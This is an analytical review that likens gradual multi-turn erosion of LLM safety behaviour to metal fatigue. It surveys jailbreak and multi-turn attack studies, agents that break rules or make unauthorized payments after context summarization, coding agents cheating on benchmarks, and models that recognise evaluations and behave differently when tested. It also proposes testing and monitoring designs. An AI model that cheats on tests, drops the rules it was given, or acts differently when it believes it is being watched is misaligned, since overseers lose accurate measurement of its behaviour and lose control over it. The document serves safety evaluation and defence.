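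*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) tested office agents by giving them harmless editing tasks before a risky one. Across nine models, the agents left a file in an unsafe state in 44.4% of cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite the highest, at 92.9%. The overall rate doesn't measure how much the harmless tasks contributed. To measure that, researchers need to make the same risky request with and without them.

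Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran this kind of comparison with the heavy load first. The experiment borrows a sales technique in which someone asks for too much, gets a refusal and then asks for less. The smaller request was for an opinion on which institution of some kind deserved a damning verdict. The larger one demanded a full ranking, a declaration that it was objectively correct and an insult for anyone who disagreed. Jordan put 60 such questions to nine models, ten times in each condition. These are the rates at which four of them granted the smaller request:

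| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After the larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

Opus 5 behaved like metal weakened by a heavy load, as did three other Claude models to a lesser degree. The other models in the table became more resistant, much as an overload can slow an existing crack in metal. Whether a model weakened or became more resistant depended on which company made it and sometimes on which of that company's models it was.

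The harmless question is harder to reconcile with the analogy, because it lowered compliance in all nine models without putting any pressure on them. It also makes it unclear what should count as an unloaded model. Refusing a larger request first made Haiku 4.5 more resistant than it was to a direct request, but much less resistant than it was after a harmless question.

The weakening doesn't seem to be general. When Jordan repeated the experiment on six models, using requests the models had refused in public safety tests, no model became significantly more compliant, and Opus 5's compliance rate fell by 13.3 points.

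### After the pressure stops

A fatigue crack doesn't heal when the part is at rest. Rest doesn't help a model either, because a conversation left overnight resumes with the same weights and the same text. Recovery requires a change in the context, either removing the pressure from the text or leaving it in and repairing its effect by adding something to counteract it. Removing the load from a cracked axle is easy but leaves the crack, so only a repair would help.

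Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, compared the two approaches on multiple-choice questions. In one example, a user insists more and more strongly that toads and frogs are different species, then asks the model to forget all that and answer from factual knowledge. The experiment tested seven small open models on two sets of 500 questions, for 14 combinations of model and question set. Shnaidman counted a combination as recovered only if the model's answers and confidence came very close to those it gave without pressure.

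| What followed the pressure | Pressure still in the context? | Combinations recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The user asked the model to ignore it | Yes | 2 of 14 |
| The user admitted being wrong | Yes | 2 of 14 |
| A system message warned about it | Yes | 2 of 14 |
| The model checked its own answer | Yes | 3 of 14 |
| A neutral summary replaced the conversation | Partly | 11 of 14 |
| A factual reconstruction replaced it | Partly | 12 of 14 |
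| The researcher deleted it | No | 14 of 14 |

The strict criterion understates how much the request to ignore the pressure helped. For Qwen2.5-7B on the harder question set, the average probability of the user's wrong answer was 8% without pressure, 97% under pressure and 34% after the request. The request therefore undid about 70% of the effect. Across the eight combinations with detailed figures, this share ranged from 20% to 99%.

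Deleting only part of the pressure left much of its effect in place. In the five combinations with the most lasting effects, the wrong answer was still 46 percentage points more likely than normal after the request to ignore the pressure. Deleting the strongest message as well lowered the gap to 41 points, and deleting the medium one too lowered it to 28. The mildest part of the pressure could sustain about 60% of the effect by itself, and the gap disappeared only when all the pressure was deleted. The conversations also contained the model's own wrong answers, so some of the lasting effect may have come from the model staying consistent with them.

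A repair can work if it is strong enough. When Shnaidman kept all the pressure but added trusted evidence, accuracy rose from 37% to 93%. But the evidence came from the benchmark's reference answers, which a real system wouldn't have. The models were also small, with at most 14 billion weights. And a wrong answer about toads is a failure of competence rather than values.

Withdrawn instructions can keep affecting a model in the same way. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), users proposed a change to a task and then rejected it, so the task was unchanged. Accuracy still fell by about 8 percentage points, though neutral discussion of the task accounted for more than half of that drop. Putting the rejected proposal in a single prompt lowered accuracy almost as much as spreading it over a conversation, so the effect didn't depend on repeated turns. *Dead text or binding clause?*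 (2026) describes a pilot test in which requirements that the user had revoked came back in 10% to 65% of cases, while models almost never broke the requirements still in force.

It is harder to say whether a model that has conceded once returns to refusing. Salmani and Lewis saw unsafe replies followed by safe ones, and Lu and colleagues' Qwen model refused a request for a fake passport in half of the runs after a stretch of practical questions. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) suggests that a recovery can look complete when it is only partial. It tracked an internal signal linked to refusal and found that questioning a proposition lowered the signal in 99 of 105 samples. Reaffirming the proposition restored the model's explicit endorsement, but the signal recovered only partly. An artificial correction to the model's internal state then restored refusal in 11 of 13 selected cases. Without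 the reaffirmation, the same correction restored refusal in none, so reaffirming had produced a partial recovery.

Changing the subject also brings a gradual recovery. Kwok and colleagues found 38 effects on the models' behaviour after users in their experiment confided something painful. Four turns of plain facts later, 30 were still detectable, and the median effect had shrunk to 58% of its original size. At a constant rate, an effect would shrink by about 13% per turn and halve in roughly five turns. The real fading may be slower, because the researchers chose effects that were large at the first measurement, and such effects tend to look smaller at the next one even if nothing has changed.

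A lingering effect isn't necessarily harmful. One user told GPT-5.6 Sol about panic attacks, then moved on to schedules and coursework. When the user mentioned having to find a document several turns later, the model advised stopping and asking an adult for help if the search set off another attack. Complete "recovery" from the earlier turns would have meant losing important context.

### What summaries leave out

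A neutral summary was one of the better remedies in Shnaidman's experiment because it left out the user's insistence. But a summary can also leave out the rules the model is supposed to follow. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave agents a standing rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then routine work, then a request that would break the rule. None of the seven models broke the rule when it was still in the context. After the software replaced the history with one short summary, they broke it 30% of the time.

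The agents broke the rule because they had lost information, not because their resistance had weakened. Agents that never received the rule broke it 47% of the time, since emailing a contract to an outside lawyer is normal. When Chen tested one model with a summary that omitted the rule, it broke the rule in 60% of runs, and putting the rule back into the same summary reduced this to zero. Violations rose by 50 points for rules that existed only in the context, but by only 6 points for norms the models had learned in training, such as not disclosing personal data.

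Repeated summarizing is closer to cumulative damage. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents three rules against cheating. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. Each summary is based on the previous one, and nothing restates a rule once it is lost.

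If every rule were equally likely to disappear each time, about 2.9 of the three would have been gone by the tenth summary. The actual loss was slower, probably because the models differed. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked an average of 2.73 rules, while those by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked only 0.51. The missing rules don't explain why agents started to cheat, since the cheating began before the first summary, but they could still matter in ordinary work. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries dropped about 6% of the features users had asked for but more than a third of the users' instructions about how to work or what to leave alone.

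### A model with a safe level

Steel appears to have an endurance limit, while the S-N curve of aluminium keeps falling. A simple equation shows what a language model would need to be more like steel:

d(t+1) = (1 − r)d(t) + p

Here d(t) is the model's distance from its intended behaviour after t exposures, p is the push from each exposure, and r is the fraction of the distance that the model recovers each time. The distance stops changing when the recovery, r × d, equals the push, at d = p/r. If p is 0.02 and r is 0.1, a model that starts at zero reaches 0.13 after ten exposures and settles at 0.2. If r is zero, the distance reaches 0.2 after ten exposures and 1 after fifty, and grows without bound.

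Suppose the model fails when its distance reaches 0.5. With r at 0.1, a push of 0.1 causes failure on the 7th exposure, a push of 0.06 on the 18th and a push of 0.051 on the 38th. A push of 0.05 never causes failure. Plotting the push against the number of exposures gives an S-N curve that levels off at 0.05, the endurance limit. Without recovery, each exposure uses up a fixed fraction of the model's life, as in Miner's rule, and every push eventually causes failure.

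The equation also predicts that a hard push does the most harm when it comes last, because the effects of earlier pushes fade. This fits the finding that escalating requests work better, but not the tests in which early evidence counted for more, so a single recovery rate probably can't describe both.

In *Drift No More*, Dongre and colleagues (2025) looked for such a steady level. They measured drift as the difference between a model's word probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, their reference for staying on task. In one task, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user asked for a chattier style and personal anecdotes. In another, models played customers of a shop or an airline. Over about eight to ten turns, drift fluctuated around a level instead of growing steadily.

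They then reminded the models of their goal at turns 4 and 7 of the customer conversations. The reminders raised an AI judge's scores for staying in role from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5, but reduced average drift by only 6% to 12%.

To estimate the steady level, the researchers fitted a line to the change in drift from each turn to the next. Its slope, −r in the equation above, was −0.96 for GPT-4.1 and −1.05 for Llama-3.1-70B without reminders, so r was close to 1 and almost nothing carried over between turns. Independent random numbers would also give a slope of about −1, since a high number is usually followed by a lower one. The result is therefore poor evidence of damage that heals, and is more consistent with drift that never accumulated.

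The effect of reminders on the steady level is uncertain too. With reminders, the estimated level fell for Llama-3.1-8B but rose slightly for Llama-3.1-70B, from 14.8 to 15.7. The smaller model's slope with reminders was −2.44, at which the equation predicts ever-wider swings, so its estimate isn't a level at which drift would settle. Dongre and colleagues also distinguish this drift, in which a model loses track of the context, from a departure from intended values. Their results don't establish that drift would level off in a model under hostile pressure.

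### Why a clean test can't prove a limit

A steady level of drift doesn't guarantee safety. A model's output is partly random, so a model that has settled at a distance of 0.2 might still have a 0.1% chance of failing on each turn, and half of all conversations would then fail within 693 turns. Even if this chance, called the hazard, falls over time, that might not be enough. If the hazard follows a Weibull curve, every conversation eventually fails, even with a shape parameter below 1, which makes the hazard fall. Some conversations can last forever only if the hazard falls so fast that its sum over all future turns is finite.

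No finite test can confirm that a given level of pressure will never cause a failure. Suppose a company runs 1,000 conversations of 100 turns each and sees no failures. If the chance of failure is the same on every turn, the company can be 95% confident that it is below about 0.003% per turn. At that rate, about a quarter of conversations would fail within 10,000 turns. If the chance of failure rises after turn 100, the test would not detect the increase.

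Measuring drift as well as failures helps only a little. In the example with a limit of 0.05, a push of 0.05 puts the model at a distance of 0.479 after 30 turns, and a push of 0.051 puts it at 0.488. The first model would never fail and the second would fail eight turns later, but few experiments could distinguish them. The near-zero drift that Menon and colleagues found over 30 steps is likewise compatible with either a safe level of pressure or a slow decline.

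Metallurgists have far more data than AI developers, and they still dispute whether steel's fatigue limit holds at very high cycle counts. For aluminium, engineers instead quote the stress it can bear for a stated number of cycles. Developers could do the same for a chatbot that ends each conversation when its context is full, because they can test it up to its maximum number of turns. An agent that summarises its history and carries on has no such maximum.

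## Do single-turn ratings overstate robustness?

Many widely used safety tests stop after a single reply, far short of a chatbot's maximum number of turns. The argument that such tests overstate robustness has four premises:

1. A single-turn rating measures one exposure of a fresh model.
2. Real use often involves many exposures in one context.
3. Failure becomes likelier as exposures add up.
4. People read the rating as if it covered such use.

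If all four hold, models are less robust in use than their ratings suggest.

Single-turn tests, which cover one exposure, are common. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) gives two prominent examples: HarmBench covers 510 harmful behaviours and AILuminate has more than 43,000 prompts, but neither goes beyond one turn. Other safety tests can be longer. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety evaluation as a check on whether the model did the right thing "given a specific input", and that input could be a 200-turn transcript.

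The number of exposures in one context depends on the product. Coding agents and companion chatbots go through many. A single-turn rating suits a program that passes each customer email to a fresh copy of a model, because each copy has only one exposure.

How people read ratings is harder to establish. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, launched a safety index in December 2026 to help users and decision-makers choose between them. The index rewards models for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). Someone choosing a model for week-long agent runs could easily assume that a high refusal score applies to the whole run. Publishers can discourage this by stating what their ratings measure. For example, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives its ratings for chemical and biological weapons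 as the chance of a break "within one attempt".

### Repeated chances are enough

The third premise requires only that the total chance of at least one failure grow over the interaction. With a constant hazard of 1% per turn, that chance reaches 63% by turn 100. The conclusion would hold even if no model ever weakened, so it doesn't depend on the fatigue analogy.

Gray Swan puts the attack success rate against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 1.4% per attempt for chemical weapons requests and 2.9% for biological ones. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 49 attempts at the chemical requests, or 24 at the biological ones.

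Compounding a per-attempt success rate as if it applied equally to everyone can greatly exaggerate the risk from a typical person, because the rate averages over skilled and unskilled attackers and over strong and weak models. In a contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model's safeguards. At that rate, 100 independent messages would include at least one success 94% of the time, and the average participant sent more than 1,200. Yet only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, broke a model. Many of the others probably sent few messages, while the successful ones averaged 133 successes each.

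Weakening would make the overstatement worse. If the hazard rose steadily from 1% to 2% over 100 turns, the total risk would be 78% instead of 63%. It would also be harder to correct for. With a constant hazard, anyone can estimate the risk of a long conversation from a short test, and the model that is safer after one turn is still safer after 100. If models weaken at different rates, a short test may not even put them in the right order. (The order can also change without weakening, if one model always fails on the same few requests while another fails occasionally on all of them.)

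### The same models on short and long tests

Sheoran and Hao (2026), in *MultiTurnPSB*, found two models that looked equally safe at first and then moved in opposite directions. They started with 466 risky questions that patients might ask a chatbot. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played a user who kept pressing for harmful advice over three more turns. These are the shares of replies that were unsafe at each turn:

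| Model | 1st reply | 2nd reply | 3rd reply | 4th reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.8% | 28.3% | 10.5% | 4.1% |

Each figure counts only the replies at that turn, so repeated chances can't explain the rise for GPT-4.1-mini. The judge saw only the latest message and reply, so the rise can't be due to the judge becoming stricter after reading a hostile conversation either. But nearly all of the rise came at the second turn, when the user's message also changed from a question to a push. About half of those pushes only restated the request. Sheoran and Hao didn't give the same pushes to fresh copies of the model, so they can't tell how much of the jump came from the history and how much from the new message.

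Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more resistant as conversations went on. It explicitly described the user's manipulation in 0.9% of its first replies and 38.8% of its fourth. Even so, its rate of unsafe first replies understates the risk over a whole conversation. At least 31.8% of conversations must contain an unsafe reply, and the share could be as high as 74.7%, the sum of the unsafe-reply rates for the four turns.

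The largest recent comparison of closed models comes from Cisco, which sells security products and so has an interest in showing that models need protection. Its research team chose the prompts and decided what counted as a success. Conley and Chang compared 15 models on 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. For nine of the models, the table gives the single-turn and multi-turn success rates, and how many independent single-prompt attempts would give the same chance of at least one success as a multi-turn attack.

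| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% | 2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% | 5 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | – |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% | – |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | – |

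For the models in the table that did worse in the multi-turn test, two to ten independent attempts in total would account for the whole gap. A conversation could plausibly include that many attempts, so these results can be explained without assuming that the models weaken as it goes on.

Amazon's three Nova models did much better in the multi-turn test. More chances to attack can't lower the total risk, so the two tests must have differed in something besides length. The most likely difference is the prompts, since Cisco's team built the two sets separately and deliberately included prompts that tend to succeed. Each gap in the table therefore combines the effects of a longer conversation and different prompts. The results are good evidence that a single-turn rating doesn't predict a multi-turn one, but weaker evidence about why.

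In Cisco's earlier study of models with public weights, multi-turn attacks succeeded 25.86% to 92.78% of the time, two to ten times the single-turn rates, according to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*.

Repeated chances to fail can't explain some of the gaps between single-turn and multi-turn results. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), DeepSeek-r1 never failed in 100 single-turn attacks but failed in 75.7% of multi-turn ones, although a monitor was watching the conversations. Zero failures in 100 attempts is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, and four independent attempts at that rate would have only about an 11% chance of producing a failure. OLMo-3.1 also had no single-turn failures, and it failed in 5% of multi-turn attacks. However, the multi-turn test used a different form of attack, so DeepSeek-r1's gap could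 come from a stronger attack, the equivalent of a heavier load, rather than from weakening over the conversation.

An average gap between single-turn and multi-turn results can also come almost entirely from one kind of attack. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether agents would make unauthorized payments. For one category of attack, they made 1 such payment in 2,184 single-turn attempts and 112 in 2,183 multi-turn attempts. In the other five categories combined, the rate rose only from about 0.03% to 0.05%. The overall increase is therefore weak evidence that long conversations make agents more vulnerable in general.

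*SEMA-Auto* counts only the last reply in a conversation. This gives short and long attacks one chance each, which makes them easier to compare, and it is the better method for detecting weakening. But a user who received dangerous instructions on turn 3 still has them if the model refuses on turn 5, so counting any unsafe reply is a better measure of the danger to the public.

### Objections

Single-turn tests may use much harsher prompts than ordinary long interactions contain. Suppose a model fails on 5% of harsh test prompts, and one ordinary turn in 1,000 is equally harsh while the rest carry no risk. The chance of failure over 100 turns is then only about 0.5%, so the single-turn rating understates the model's robustness. As a rough rule, a single-turn rating is too optimistic when an interaction contains more than one prompt as harsh as those in the test.

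This is a good reply to anyone who compounds a rating from an adversarial test over every message an ordinary user sends. It works less well when long use brings a kind of pressure that the test lacks. An engineer wouldn't assume that a part can survive years of vibration because it passed a harsh pull test. Similarly, a test made up of requests for help with weapons includes nothing like three weeks of flattery about a mathematical discovery, or a growing record of trades made towards the wrong goal.

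Another objection is that some current models hold steady or even become more careful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in the medical test, and GPT-5.1 kept its investment goal under pressure and recovered from an inherited transcript. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* lists "caution that builds up", which sounds like the opposite of wear, among the behaviours that developers may need to manage. These cases count against a general claim that models weaken. But even if the chance of failure on each turn stays constant, the chance of at least one failure grows with the length of the conversation, unless the chance on each turn is zero.

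A simulated user may push less hard than a real one. When Sheoran and Hao had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play the hostile user, it refused to write 8% of the second messages and 54% of the fourth. Their software passed these refusals to the model under test as if a patient had sent them, which spoiled the later turns. A simulated user may also be more persistent than a real one, since people get bored and leave.

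Human testers still find failures after a refusal. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a covert test by the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all refused the investigators' initial requests. The investigators persisted and, in less than 12 hours per chatbot, obtained information that the office judged viable for planning an attack. Persistence mattered, but it could have worked by giving the investigators more chances or by weakening the models.

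A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. The main example in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) is Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic analysed the model's internal state and found that in 43% of audit transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how the behaviour changed. If models behave better when they think someone is testing them, short and long tests both overstate robustness. A long artificial conversation may also give the model more clues that it is being tested.

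In deployment, filters outside the model also block requests and replies, and companies can suspend accounts based on monitoring. Conley and Chang tested models without these additions, so their rates don't describe a finished product. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), for example, an early version of the model with its biological filters off rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, while versions with full production safeguards always refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request.

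*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost an attacker to break a model's safeguards reliably. The safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. This cost reflects an attacker's whole effort, so it is closer to a fatigue life than a single-turn rating is.

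Filters lower the hazard per turn, but the remaining risk still accumulates. If a filter stops 90% of failures at random, a hazard of 1% per turn falls to 0.1%, and the risk over 100 turns falls from 63% to about 10%. Suspending an account after a few suspicious messages can help more, because it limits the number of attempts.

False alarms accumulate in the same way. Sheoran and Hao used a classifier to add a warning to risky messages, which cut GPT-4.1-mini's unsafe fourth replies from 78.8% to 26.6%. But the classifier also flagged 45% of harmless messages. A better classifier, which they didn't use for the warnings, flagged 16%. Even at that rate, ten harmless messages would have an 83% chance of triggering at least one false alarm, if the errors were independent. The test used harmless messages chosen to look dangerous, so the rate should be lower in ordinary conversations.

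### A test with used contexts

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of earlier exposures on a model. A better test would give the same model the same probe, such as a particular harmful request, after different histories. One group of copies would get the probe in an empty context, a second after a conversation in which a user had been pressing for something harmful, and a third after a friendly conversation of the same length.

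Suppose the model complies with the probe request 1% of the time with no history, 2% after the friendly conversation and 6% after the hostile one. Length adds about 0.7 to the log-odds of compliance, and pressure adds about another 1.1. A researcher who compared only the no-history and hostile conditions would attribute the whole increase to pressure.

The researcher would also vary how hard and how long the user pushes. For example, users could push at four levels of strength, and the probe could follow after 1, 10, 50 or 200 turns. The researcher could set the levels by measuring how often each type of push succeeds on fresh copies. Plotting the strength of the push against the number of turns by which half of the conversations have failed would then give something close to an S-N curve. If the curve levelled off, that would suggest an endurance limit within the range tested.

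To make the results easier to interpret, the researcher should fix the user's messages in advance, so that the load doesn't change in response to the model. The probe should go to a copy of the context, so that it doesn't affect the rest of the conversation. The researcher should also probe every conversation, including those in which the model has already given in. Dropping those would leave only the conversations in which the model held up best, which could hide weakening.

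Sending the same messages to fresh copies of the model gives a baseline for how often a conversation would fail through repeated chances alone. Suppose each of ten messages causes a failure in 2% of fresh copies. If the history made no difference, about 82% of ten-turn conversations would pass without a failure. A rate of 60% would indicate that the model weakens over the conversation, while 95% would indicate that it grows more resistant. This comparison works only if each message makes sense on its own. For example, "Go on" is harmless in an empty context but may not be after a dangerous question.

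Some conversations will reach the end of the test without a failure, so the researcher knows only that their "life" is longer than the test. Statisticians call this censoring. Survival analysis accounts for these conversations without leaving them out, which would make the model seem weaker than it is, or counting them as permanent successes, which would make it seem stronger.

Such a test would need a lot of data when failures are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2% at the usual significance level, a researcher needs about 2,300 independent conversations in each group. Detecting a rise from 1% to 6% takes only about 200 per group. Using 2,300 copies of one transcript would not be enough, because the result might depend on something peculiar to that transcript.

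### What a clean result allows

Suppose a model passes 300 independent single-turn tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of a perfect score is

(1 − p)^300

A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 single-turn tests in a row. At 95% confidence, 300 clean tests therefore rule out failure rates above about 1%. In general, n clean tests put the upper limit at about 3/n. A model that fails on 1% of turns would probably fail at least once in a 100-turn conversation, even if its alignment didn't weaken.

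To show with single-turn tests that the risk of failure over 100 turns is below 1%, a developer would have to show that the risk per turn is below about 0.01%. That takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, plus an assumption that the risk per turn doesn't rise as the conversation goes on. Running 300 conversations of 100 turns each without a failure also produces 30,000 replies, but it supports the same claim without that assumption because it measures the 100-turn risk directly. The long conversations take more compute, because the model has to process a growing context at every turn.

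These limits apply only to conversations like those in the test, and only if the trials are independent. If 300 replies come from three long conversations, one unusually friendly user could account for 100 of them, so we learn much less than we would from 300 replies in separate conversations.

### What developers test

Some developers already test more than single prompts. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* lists extended multi-turn conversations among the company's pre-release checks. One of Anthropic's system cards (safety reports published with its models) has separate sections for single-turn and multi-turn results on harmful requests, so readers don't have to infer one from the other.

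Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 behaved similarly to Claude Opus 4.8 in multi-turn tests, with fewer failures and borderline replies in a new multi-turn test on election integrity. Safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's chat service improved the handling of harmful requests in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes mixed results on its standard safety evaluations compared with Mythos 5.

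Comparisons like these can reveal that a new model is worse than the old one. They are less useful for judging how long either can safely run, because two models can behave alike and both get worse after turn 50. A graph of the hazard at each turn, along with the length of the longest conversation tested, would let customers compare the test with their own use. Kasneci and Kasneci likewise ask developers to report safety over time under realistic working conditions.

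### Fixed life or regular inspection

If a part will eventually fatigue, engineers can retire it after a fixed number of cycles, whether or not it has cracked. This is called safe-life design, and engineers use it for helicopters and for parts that are very difficult to repair. It depends on a good estimate of the loads, because a part may crack before its retirement date if service is rougher than expected. The alternative is to inspect parts regularly for cracks.

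A turn cap, such as the one Microsoft put on Bing, gives a context a fixed service life, and an automatic reset after a set number of steps does the same for an agent. Both are simple and work without detecting drift. But if failure is equally likely on every turn, 20 conversations of five turns carry the same total risk as one of 100, so splitting the same number of turns into shorter conversations doesn't reduce a company's total failures across all its users. The cap helps if models become more likely to fail as a conversation goes on, if it makes people talk less overall, or if it ends a conversation that has already gone wrong.

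Resets can also do harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have become safer because it recognised a pattern across the user's messages, and a reset before each message would have deleted the pattern.

Language models are easier to inspect than metal in one respect. An engineer has to take a part out of service to examine it closely, but a developer can copy an agent's context mid-run and test the copy while the original continues. If the copy grants a request it should refuse, the developer can stop the run or return to an earlier saved context. The developer would still have to repair separately anything the agent had already done outside the context.

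The interval between inspections has to be shorter than the time between the first detectable sign and the failure. That may be feasible for slow drift, such as an agent gradually losing track of its instructions, but it is harder for sudden changes. GPT-4.1-mini's unsafe rate more than doubled between its first and second replies, so an inspection every ten turns would have come too late.

Regularly repeating a fixed test on a released model can reveal another kind of change, where the developer has altered the model or its filters since launch. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeatedly giving the same 542 biology prompts to models from ten developers. Between October 6 and November 5, 2026, most scores barely changed, but one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57%. Such testing can't reveal drift within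 a particular customer's long run, because detecting that requires inspecting the run's own context.

Aircraft designers also build structures so that other parts can carry the load if one fails. Kasneci and Kasneci similarly recommend letting an agent's model propose high-risk actions but requiring an independent check to approve them. This check limits the damage from a failure at any step, including one that neither a turn cap nor an inspection would have prevented.
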